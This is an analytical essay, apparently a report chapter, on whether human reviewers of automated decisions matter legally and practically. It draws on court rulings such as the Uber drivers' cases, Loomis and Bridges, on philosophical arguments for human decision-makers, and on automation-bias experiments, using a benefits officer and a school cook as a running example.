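In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One was about four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, and the other two were about access to data. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, the court found that several of the platforms' practices involved automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for the probability of fraud.

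Uber replied that employees in its risk team had reviewed the deactivations. The lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court called the reviews not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, or that they had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. In practice this put the burden of proof on Uber, which held the records and could have produced them if the reviews had been thorough.

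The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling in the case of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

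The drivers' right to an explanation of the automated decision depended on winning the argument about the reviewers. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that companies have an incentive to describe their systems as having a human in the loop when human involvement takes a decision outside these protections. The Amsterdam ruling makes such a description less useful to them, at least when somebody sues.

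### Conditions on algorithms in public decisions

In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council accepted that public bodies could take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The law under review already required these bodies to tell people about the algorithm, to explain its main features on request and to offer an appeal that a machine could not decide alone. The Council added that the agency must control the algorithm and be able to explain in detail how it had treated a particular person. An agency therefore could not rely solely on a system that revised its own rules without human validation. The initial decision did not require a human to consider the file, as long as somebody understood the rules well enough to defend them.

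Italy's Council of State took a stricter position after an algorithm assigned teachers to posts under a 2015 school reform. The algorithm sent some highly ranked teachers far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had wanted, and nobody could explain why. In April 2019 the judges ruled for the teachers, holding that the software's rule must be knowable and open to full court review. In December they added that the process must include human input that can check, validate or refute the automated result, and that the decision must remain attributable to the authority with the power to make it.

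The Wisconsin Supreme Court required less transparency in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The program's developer would not reveal how it weighted its factors. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy and because it was based on data about groups.

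The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such a score, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or to treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person could safely remain in the community. Judges had to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence, and reports had to warn them of the program's limitations. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That statement helped persuade the court to uphold the sentence, but it is hard to test, and a judge who had relied heavily on the score might sincerely believe the same thing.

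A Canadian judge was satisfied with even less in *Haghshenas* (2023). Canada had refused a work permit to an Iranian applicant, who complained about Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process applications. The Federal Court considered the use of artificial intelligence irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and reviewed the officer's reasons in the ordinary way.

English courts have twice dealt with automated public systems without making the outcome depend on whether a human made the decision. Sales describes a 2020 case, *Johnson*, that closely resembles the school cook's. The rules for Universal Credit counted wages in the month they arrived, so a worker whose payday moved because of a weekend could appear to have earned two months' wages in one month and lose benefits. The government defended the rule as necessary for automated calculations covering millions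 of people, but the Court of Appeal held the rule irrational. The ruling corrected the error for everyone in the same position, which an attentive officer could not have done.

The other case, *Bridges*, concerned live facial recognition by the South Wales police. Officers checked each apparent match before acting on it, and the lower court gave weight to this. The Court of Appeal held that the check did not fulfil the force's duty to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and noted that people also misidentify faces.

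### Judgments written with AI

In 2023 a Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT in a case about medical costs for an autistic child and included its answers in the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court found in 2024 that this had not violated due process, because the judge had reached the decision and worked out the reasons for it before consulting ChatGPT. The court warned that AI could not replace a judge's own reasoning.

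In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a robbery conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge, after finding that the judgment still contained a chatbot's line offering text ready to copy and paste. The two courts seem to have agreed on the principle, and the cases differed mainly in whether anyone could show that the judge had reasoned independently. A British tax judge addressed this problem in advance in 2025 by disclosing that he had used an AI tool to summarise documents, and stating that he had checked the summaries and was responsible for the decision.

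Parties have raised the same objection to private arbitration. In April 2025, the petition in *LaPaglia v. Valve* asked a federal court in California to set aside an award, alleging that the arbitrator had handed his role to AI. The petitioner cited stylistic signs, factual claims with no basis in the record, and the arbitrator's remark that he had used ChatGPT for other writing. He argued that the parties had agreed to have a particular person decide, so an arbitrator who delegated the task exceeded his powers. This argument for human input rests on consent, so it would hold even if the AI were the better arbitrator.

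An appeals court can sometimes overturn a ruling for errors in its text without asking who did the thinking behind it. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a divorce order because it relied on non-existent cases, which the trial judge had apparently taken from a draft by one side's lawyer.

### How the benefits officer would fare

These rulings do not establish a single test, but the courts keep relying on the same few facts. One is whether the human has the authority to change the result. The officer can grant the benefit, which would probably satisfy the Canadian court. An Italian judge would also ask whether her working conditions gave her a realistic chance to refute the software's output.

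The officer could have looked at the payslips, unlike the weights in Loomis's score, but never did, so their availability would not help the office much. The Amsterdam court considered what reviewers actually knew and whether they had heard from the driver. Here, the cook had no chance to explain her two payrolls before the refusal.

None of the rulings sets a minimum time for human review, but a lawsuit against the American insurer Cigna may bring courts closer to setting one. Cigna members alleged that company doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal that an algorithm had selected, although the health plan promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

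The cook's lawyer should also ask how often officers depart from a red bar. If they almost never do, the office begins to look like the banks in the SCHUFA case. The comparison is imperfect because the CJEU was concerned about a gap between two companies, whereas here one office is responsible for both the software's use and the refusal. Officers may also rarely depart from a red bar because the software is usually right. Their decisions in cases where the software later proved wrong would be more informative.

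*Pintarich* would probably not help the cook. The officer intended to refuse the application, and the letter stated that refusal. Her mental process may be enough even if it lasted only eight seconds. If the provider changed the setting so that refusals went out while the officer was at lunch, the majority's reasoning could imply that nobody had made a decision. The cook's application would then still be pending, and there might be no decision to appeal.

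Most of these courts looked for more than a named person. They asked whether the person could explain the result, had heard the other side or had reached an independent conclusion. This counts against the view that the law needs only someone to blame or a reassuring presence. The courts did not ask for evidence that reviewers reduced errors, which suggests that the law requires human input more to justify decisions than to correct them. However, judges may value reasons because giving reasons is their own job, and a court hearing one person's case seldom receives statistics about thousands of others.

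The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. The drivers had the support of a union and a data organisation, Pintarich had several hundred thousand dollars at stake, and the Argentine judge left the chatbot's words in the judgment. People who receive an ordinary refusal with an official's name at the bottom usually have no reason to suspect that the official didn't read their file, and many who do suspect it can't afford to sue. Organisations can also settle the claims they expect to lose. Rubber-stamping may therefore be much more common than the rulings suggest. Careful review may be too, because nobody has a reason to go to court when a reviewer finds the second payroll and grants the benefit.

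## Arguments that a legal decision needs a human author

Most of these judges looked for someone who had thought about the case, but few had to explain why it should be a human. Koulu noticed that legal scholars also seldom explain this at length, although they present human participation as indispensable. A few scholars have tried, and their arguments matter because a successful one would give lawmakers a reason to require a person even where the machine makes fewer mistakes.

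### Taking part and understanding

*The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the philosopher John Danaher, is about the legitimacy of public decisions, meaning whatever gives a coercive procedure rightful authority over people. Danaher used "algocracy" to mean a system of government organised around computer algorithms, which collect and arrange the information behind decisions and so limit what people in the system can do. Such a system may employ many people, and the cook's benefits office would count as an algocracy.

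Some theorists judge a procedure's legitimacy by its results, and others by how it treats people. Danaher thinks both matter. If only results counted, an inquiry could mistreat a witness whenever this produced more accurate evidence. But if results did not count at all, no one could criticize a respectful procedure for regularly leading to terrible decisions.

He modelled his argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. If good results make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at achieving them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resisted this conclusion because a procedure that binds people must rest on reasons they can grasp. Danaher put software in the experts' place:

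1. A public procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's example was an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf, so that unrelated products end up side by side. The workers know that the system saves space and time, but they cannot find anything without its directions. He feared that public offices would end up in the same position by starting with software that officials can understand and adding to it until nobody can.

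Danaher argued that it is not enough for people to know roughly what a system does, for instance that the tax office's software picks out likely evaders. Because citizens are moral equals, he thought, a government that coerces them must let them examine and challenge the factors it uses, though they need not understand every technical detail. He also doubted that governments could insist on intelligible software, because of trade secrets, the nature of machine learning and the way programmers build new code on top of old. That doubt looks weaker than it did in 2016, since current systems can produce fluent explanations of their results, but those explanations may not describe what actually produced the results.

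The first premise is easier to dispute, because people already live under many procedures they don't understand. Few taxpayers could explain how an official calculated their bill. Danaher accepted that people depend on experts and replied that we should overcome this dependence if we can. His answer is consistent, but it makes the objection apply to modern government in general, so it gives no reason for a special rule about software.

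Danaher also did not think that a human reviewer would solve the problem. He found two difficulties with Article 15 of the 1995 directive. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewer has nothing to review. If specialists can interpret it, citizens and courts have to trust the specialists, which is the rule by experts that worried Estlund. Danaher also discussed human-computer chess teams, in which top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. A reviewer who improves results by deferring to the machine is not taking part in the sense Danaher's first premise requires.

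Danaher's argument can't support an absolute rule that a human must decide, because he accepted that the benefits of these systems have to be weighed against the loss of participation. He did not conclude that governments should dismantle them. Software can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and it may be fairer. Danaher cited Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation can protect minorities from officials' biases, and that members of a privileged majority may prefer human officials because those biases work in their favour. He did not endorse this suggestion, since programmers can build the same biases into software.

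In the cook's case, the software added up her wages and compared the total with a limit, a calculation anybody can understand. But she had no chance to take part, because nobody asked her about the two payroll entries. A letter showing her both figures and inviting a reply would have met Danaher's first premise better than the officer did.

### What a calculation leaves out

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt (2019) began with how people form an identity. She drew on the social psychologist George Herbert Mead's distinction between the "I" and the "me". When a woman describes herself as a cook, a tenant or a mother, she produces a "me" that does not include the "I" doing the describing. Other people's descriptions also shape her, but ordinary language is ambiguous enough that she can dispute them and become someone they did not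 expect.

Hildebrandt argues that software can compute the same person's behaviour in several ways, each giving a different picture of who that person is, and that people need room to move between these pictures to act as agents. An institution that treats one computation as the truth takes away some of this room, even if the computation is accurate, because it rearranges the person's surroundings to fit. She concludes that the law should protect people from being defined by any single computation.

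Hildebrandt argues that there is always more than one way to do the calculation. For example, a cook is ineligible if the software counts her wages by the month in which her employer reports them, but eligible if it counts them by the month in which she earned them. This argument is easy to confuse with the claim that everyone has a small inner core that computers cannot reach, which Hildebrandt rejects.

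Officials reduced people to categories long before they had computers, and the law could hardly work otherwise. A housing scheme with an income limit has to separate applicants above the limit from those below it. An officer's stereotype may also be harder to change than a formula. Hildebrandt could reply that people share a language with the person who holds a stereotype and can argue with them, whereas automated predictions can shape people's choices without their noticing. But this reply is about how easily people can contest a classification, and it also applies to any official who refuses to listen.

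Her remedy fits that reading, since she would keep machine learning but make it "agonistic". The people a system will affect would help choose its task, its measure of success and the data it learns from, and could dispute its results. People would also have a practical right to refuse to be computed, or to be computed differently. Sue Anne Teo (2025) raises a related worry about human rights law, that AI challenges the basic conceptions on which the framework depends.

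Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, makes a more traditional argument about dignity. Automating decisions about people's rights risks treating those people purely as means, which casts doubt on the decisions' legitimacy, especially when a public authority makes them. But an officer who presses a button every eight seconds to meet her manager's target does not treat the person whose case she is deciding as an end either.

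Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that algorithms tend to use what they can count and leave out what they can't, which changes the decision itself. For example, an official who began by asking whether a family needed help ends up asking whether a figure exceeds a limit. Judging people also involves moral and emotional considerations that, in their view, algorithms may never be able to take into account. They add that people often review algorithmic output badly. Together, these points favour having a person consider the case from the start rather than check the software's answer at the end.

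### Judges who could be judged

The arguments so far depend partly on what machines can't do yet. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, wanted one that would survive if machines became better than people in every measurable way. They granted that humans can still catch some of a machine's errors, but expected this justification to weaken as the technology improved. Their own argument concerns equality:

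1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. A machine cannot stand trial, go to prison or lose its home.
3. A machine should therefore not judge people, even if it would judge them more accurately.

Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror could one day be the defendant, and knowing this gives the verdict what they call a "there but for the grace of god" quality. They suggest that, by the same reasoning, the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants.

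Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replied that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If the point of exposing judges to their own kind of judgment is to discourage cruelty and favouritism, role-reversibility might be necessary only while humans do the judging, because software has no career to advance or friends to protect, and its owners can test it for bias.

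Henderson and Brennan-Marquez offer a possible answer in a second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Mercy usually means giving someone less punishment than the rules allow, when no rule requires the reduction. Programmers can write a rule that reduces the penalty for a first offence, but that would not be mercy in this sense, because the person who benefits is getting what the rule provides.

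Mercy has its own drawbacks, because officials are free to withhold it and may do so unevenly. In *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, Albert and Brown (2024) want human overseers to serve as a machine's conscience, since people can judge whether and how far to follow a rule. (Albert is chief privacy officer at the payroll company Automatic Data Processing, though the views in the article are personal.) But they observe that people show mercy and forgiveness with social hierarchies in mind. A school cook therefore has reason to worry about where an official would rank her.

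Role reversal is also only a theoretical possibility in many human decisions. The benefits officer may well need housing support herself one day, but a senior judge almost certainly won't, and an official who rules on asylum claims will not be claiming asylum from the same government. If the first premise requires a realistic chance of changing places, it rules out many current human decision-makers. If a theoretical chance is enough, it is less clear why that chance should make anyone judge more humanely.

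Democratic equality might instead apply when people make the rules. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) describes an imagined new democracy in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model, Judge.AI, applies them. Because the legislators would be subject to those laws like everyone else, this would preserve a kind of role-reversibility for decisions that the rules fully determine, such as whether an income exceeds a limit. It would not help with verdicts and sentences that leave room for discretion, where Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is most persuasive.

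### Owning the reasons

One argument for a human author starts from the claim, often made by lawyers, that an authority owes people reasons. A person subject to a coercive decision is entitled to reasons she can dispute. The dispute is meaningful only if somebody holds those reasons, defends them against her reply and gives them up if the reply is good. Software does not hold reasons in this sense, so a person must hold them.

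Hildebrandt's distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it supports part of this argument. An explanation describes how a result came about, while a justification gives the legal grounds for it. A court can't justify a ruling by describing the judge's politics or breakfast, even if these influenced the outcome. Nor could it convict a defendant because an algorithm predicts guilt accurately, however well everyone understood the algorithm. A bank, however, may refuse credit on trivial grounds if contract law allows it and the bank does not discriminate.

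But the distinction also weakens the case for a human author. Hildebrandt says that an automated decision should be justifiable independently of how the system reached it. If so, an official who had no part in producing the decision could check that the legal grounds apply and adopt it, taking responsibility for the justification without being the decision's author. She would still have to do more than click to approve it, because she would need to know the grounds and read the file.

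In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that the reasons for a legal decision don't have to be anyone's own. He asked readers to imagine a program that converses like a human, then learns to argue like a lawyer and regularly beats human lawyers in brief-writing contests. The same technology could write judicial opinions. If its opinions regularly beat those of human judges in such contests, and engineers could protect it from hacking, Volokh thought we should in principle accept it as a judge, even though its opinions involved no human judgment. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he told an audience at Stanford that it would be hard to defend preferring judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

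The reason-giving argument faces a serious challenge because a judicial opinion consists of reasons. If the losing party finds that the opinion answers all her objections, it isn't obvious what she gains from knowing that a person wrote it.

Persuasiveness is an imperfect test, though, because a gifted advocate can write a convincing opinion for the wrong side. Volokh's supporters can reply that we have no better test for human judges, whose opinions also have to persuade people who disagree about the right answer. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that even an AI that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would reach them in the wrong way, by relying on correlations between things such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. He opposes AI judges for this reason, although he has criticised one of the best-known arguments against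 them.

A defender of Volokh can ask why it should matter who or what wrote a correct and well-argued decision. One answer is that people who give a reason commit themselves to it. A judge who excuses one late filing because the post was slow will have to explain herself if she refuses to excuse the next. Designers could make software follow its earlier rulings too, so consistency alone doesn't require a human. But software can't be answerable, which means being the person who can be called on to give reasons for a decision and bear its consequences. An official can lose her job over a bad decision, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a program.

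Volokh wrote about a hypothetical program, but seven years later Jeffrey Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, told American trial lawyers that AI can already read both sides' papers, analyse the issues and competently draft a ruling. He thought overburdened courts would probably find this irresistible. Written reasons used to be fair evidence that someone had thought about a case, because they were hard to produce without thinking. Now a judge who signs a good machine-written draft may have examined the case no more closely than the benefits officer did, and the losing party cannot tell from the text.

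Kieffaber's article goes further than Volokh's by treating machine judges as the logical result of a popular legal theory. Textualists believe judges should apply the meaning of a law's words without adding their own views about its purpose or what would be fair. Kieffaber argues that a consistent textualist should welcome a machine that interprets texts better than the typical federal judge. Judge.AI could also give advisory opinions, so people could find out how it would rule before they acted. The cook could have entered her payslips in advance and discovered the double count.

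The argument has little force for non-textualists, and Kieffaber expects most self-described textualists to reject it. A faithful reading of a text can also produce a predictable injustice. The Universal Credit rule in *Johnson* worked exactly as written, and judges had to look beyond the arithmetic to find it irrational.

### A right to a better machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considered four possible grounds for such a right when the state gives people benefits or coerces them: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and wider effects on society. He concluded that none of them supports a general right.

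On accuracy, Huq pointed out that American constitutional law requires a process that keeps errors acceptably rare across many cases, rather than a correct decision in every case. Machine learning often makes fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. He also questioned the contrast between human and machine decisions. People choose a system's goals, collect its data and maintain it, so every machine decision has some human input. A right to a human decision must therefore be a right to human involvement after the machine has classified the person, and its supporters have to explain why that timing matters.

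Huq described one incident of the kind that makes people want a human decision, and another showing that insisting on one can leave people worse off. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged a woman named Catherine Taylor, who was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. In Flint, Michigan, the city had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment in 2018, and its crews then found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

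Huq proposed a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the predicted outcome. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports him and adds that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

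The equality part is difficult because Huq accepts that a system cannot satisfy every common measure of fairness at once. Suppose software screens 1,000 applicants in each of two districts. In both, it flags 80% of the ineligible applicants, and 80% of those it flags are ineligible. In the first district, 500 applicants are ineligible. The software flags 400 of them, along with 100 of the 500 eligible applicants, or 20%. In the second district, only 100 are ineligible. The software flags 80 of them, along with 20 of the 900 eligible applicants, or about 2%. A flag is equally reliable in both districts, but an eligible applicant in the first is nine times as likely to be flagged. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and this is a moral choice that no measurement can settle. People can make it once, when they design or approve the system, without reviewing every file.

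Huq is also sceptical about individual appeals, and warned in Psyche that they can make a system less accurate overall if the wrong people use them. Suppose a school's software gets 50 of 1,000 grades wrong. Ten of those students appeal, and eight get the correct grade. A hundred students with low but correct grades also appeal, because their parents are wealthy and persistent, and the reviewers wrongly raise 30 of those grades. The school now has 72 wrong grades instead of 50. Huq would have reviewers examine the tool's overall performance as well as individual complaints.

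This would help the next person in the cook's position more than it would help her. Reviewers who examined refusals in bulk might trace many of them to changes of payroll company, but perhaps only after she had lost her flat. Huq's right is to a good decision system, so it does not guarantee anyone a correct result.

Huq would still not allow machine decisions where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where a decision involves moral judgment. He also thinks that many matters now decided at trial are unsuitable for machine learning. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend the jury, so Huq would not automate much of what they most want to protect. He and they disagree more about bail, sentencing and welfare, where officials make many predictions but may also need to show mercy.

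### Decisions that nobody wrote

The sceptics could make more use of Koulu's observation that the law accepts decisions only from humans or from entities it treats as similar to humans, such as companies. The law has long justified those decisions by referring to human agency, even when they emerged from processes inside an organisation. On this view, having a person oversee software is another way to present its decisions as human.

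Thirty years ago, the cook's application might have passed through a post room, a clerk who typed in her wages, another who looked up the limit in a table, and a supervisor who signed a batch of letters. A committee would have drafted the table, and perhaps nobody would have considered the refusal as a whole. Even so, few lawyers would have called the refusal void for lack of an author. In *Carltona*, the court treated an official's decision as the minister's.

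This weakens any argument that a single mind must form the decision, including the strict version of the reason-giving argument, but it weakens the other arguments less. Each clerk in the old office understood their own step, so a determined lawyer could have found the mistake by questioning them in turn. The clerks were also citizens who might have needed housing support, so they satisfied role-reversibility even though none of them was the author of the decision. Danaher worried that software can make it impossible to reconstruct a decision this way, and the existence of large bureaucracies does not answer that worry.

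### Whether a token reviewer would be enough

These arguments differ on whether rubber-stamping is enough. A reviewer who can neither understand the software's output nor change it is worse off than the benefits officer. The table shows whether her presence would satisfy each argument.

| Argument | What it requires | Is the token reviewer enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Participation and comprehension (Danaher) | People can examine and challenge the grounds of decisions that bind them | No |
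| Incomputability (Hildebrandt) | People can contest one computation of who they are with another | No |
| Role-reversibility as equal status (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | Whoever judges could face the same kind of judgment | In form only |
| Role-reversibility as a source of mercy (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez) | Whoever judges can choose to be lenient | No |
| Reason-giving by an author | The decision-maker's own reasons led to the result | No |
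| Reason-giving by an answerable person | Someone defends the result and bears the consequences | Only if bearing the consequences is enough |
| Well-calibrated decisions (Huq) | The system is accurate and fair enough overall | She is unnecessary |
| Persuasive opinions (Volokh) | The opinion is at least as good as a human judge's | She is unnecessary |

"In form only" is probably too generous a description of the reviewer's role. She could lose her own home one day, so she has the status that role reversal requires. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value role reversal for its effect on judging, and she doesn't judge anything.

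Answerability is the only remaining argument under which a token reviewer's presence might be enough, and only if answering for a decision just means taking the blame for it. If it also means giving reasons, her presence is not enough, because she can't explain an output she doesn't understand. Whether it is fair to blame someone for what she could not control is a separate problem. But a legislature that accepts token reviewers can find support only in this weak version of answerability, which is the hardest to distinguish from the liability explanation.

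EU data protection authorities do not accept such reviewers. In guidance that Hildebrandt cites, they call this routine approval a "fabrication of human involvement". Their position makes much more sense if the purpose of Article 22 is to ensure that decisions are justified than if the law only requires a person's name on the letter.

The real benefits officer can change the result and could understand the file if she read it, so she is in a better position than the reviewer in the table. More time would let her satisfy the arguments from mercy and reason-giving. It would do less to satisfy Danaher's and Hildebrandt's arguments, which are about what the cook herself can understand and dispute. Neither strictly requires an official to approve every file. It would serve both better to tell applicants what the software calculated, let them reply, and give someone the power to act on the reply.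 The British reform of 2025 comes closer to this than a rule that requires an officer to approve every refusal, although it lets the reply come after the decision.

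## Experiments on whether people correct machine errors

Experiments can test the correction explanation more directly than the other three. It depends on people catching some of a machine's mistakes when they check its output, without adding too many of their own. Engineers and psychologists had reasons to doubt this long before most of these laws existed.

In 1951 American researchers led by the psychologist Paul Fitts wrote a report on air traffic control that listed people as better at improvising and judgment, and machines as better at speed and repetition. Engineers used this "Fitts list" to assign each task to whichever did it better. Many defences of human oversight rest on the same idea, with software doing the routine work and a person supplying the judgment.

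Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this approach was no longer sufficient. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which was to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

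Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without practice, and a failing plant usually needs a more skilled operator than one running normally. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to find out. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would never acquire. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

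Her most serious objection is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," even if the operator is alert and skilled. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

The benefits officer gets a new file every eight seconds, so she is more like the operator filling in the log than someone waiting for a rare alarm. Her task is possible because the school cook's payslips are evidence that does not depend on the software. But if she has not worked out anyone's income by hand for years, she will probably be slower to recognise a double payroll entry.

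Bainbridge expected people to keep a role in automated systems anyway, partly because "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". She gave this political acceptability explanation four decades before the AI Act.

### Obeying the computer against the gauges

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment on automation bias that she and two colleagues published in 1999. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the gauges were always right but that the aid was not. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave false instructions for six others.

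Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, although a correct instrument on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Skitka calls a missed event an omission error and an obeyed false instruction a commission error. The officer who refused the cook made a commission error by acting on a red bar that the payslips contradicted.

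On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, though a correlation among 39 people can't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

Overall, the students responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events with the aid and 84 without it. An agency that counted only total errors would therefore keep the aid. But the students often failed to correct the aid when it made an error, which is when the human check was needed.

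Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulation described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alert, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Yet they said afterwards that the alert alone would not justify a shutdown. People's accounts of how they use a machine are therefore weak evidence of how they use it, which is another reason for caution about the sentencing judge's assurance in *Loomis* that the risk score had made no difference.

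### Risk scores and lay judges

Unlike Skitka's students, who had better information than the machine, the people Green and Chen tested in *Disparate Interactions* (2019) had almost no information that the machine lacked. Green and Chen showed each of 554 American crowdworkers short profiles of 25 real criminal defendants and asked them to estimate the probability that every defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Some participants also saw the prediction of a risk tool about as accurate as COMPAS, the program in *Loomis*.

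Each prediction earned a score of 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who predicted 30% for a defendant who kept to the terms scored 1 − 0.09, or 0.91. Participants averaged 0.756 on their own and 0.786 with the tool, but the tool alone scored 0.807. Seeing the tool's predictions therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap, and participants would have closed the rest by adopting those predictions unchanged. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw the predictions did better than the tool.

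The participants could not tell how well they were doing. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and their opinion of the tool's accuracy was not significantly related to how accurate it had been on their cases. They also raised the tool's risk estimate more often for black defendants (30%) than for white ones (22%). EU lawmakers cited preventing discrimination as one reason for restricting automated decisions, but human reviewers can introduce it too.

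The participants had a harder task than most laws set for human reviewers, because they saw only the five facts that the tool used, plus the defendant's race and gender, and could not open a file or ask a question. The experiment shows that untrained people weigh a few facts less well than a formula does. It doesn't show how well they would use information the tool lacked, such as the cook's payslips.

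### How a reviewer can catch errors and still do harm

Suppose the city's software gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. The officer corrects 30 of these, but she also overrules the software in 50 of the 900 cases it got right. The 70 errors she left and the 50 she introduced make 120 wrong decisions, 20 more than the software made alone.

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one and *s* the chance that she spoils a right one. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, her review reduces errors only when

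*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently *c*/*s* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

When the software is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one, and when it is wrong 1% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. The reviewer must therefore be more discerning when the software is better. The condition is easier to meet if wrongly refusing someone is much worse than wrongly paying them and the reviewer can overturn only refusals.

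*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A *g* of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

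People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (*g* = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger for tasks that involved choosing from fixed options (*g* = −0.27), such as granting or refusing. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

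One study in this set used an AI system that was 73% accurate at two different tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. To beat the AI alone at either task, people had to be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct one of its wrong answers as to reject a right one, and they did so only when identifying birds. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

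This is awkward for laws that rely on a reviewer to correct errors. Agencies tend to buy software for work they think it will do better than their staff, and in such cases a reviewer is most likely to make the results worse than the software's alone. Better software can still improve the final decisions, even while the reviewer takes away more of its advantage, because people working with AI did much better than people alone where the AI was stronger (*g* = 0.74). It therefore doesn't follow that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, as Wilson and colleagues infer.

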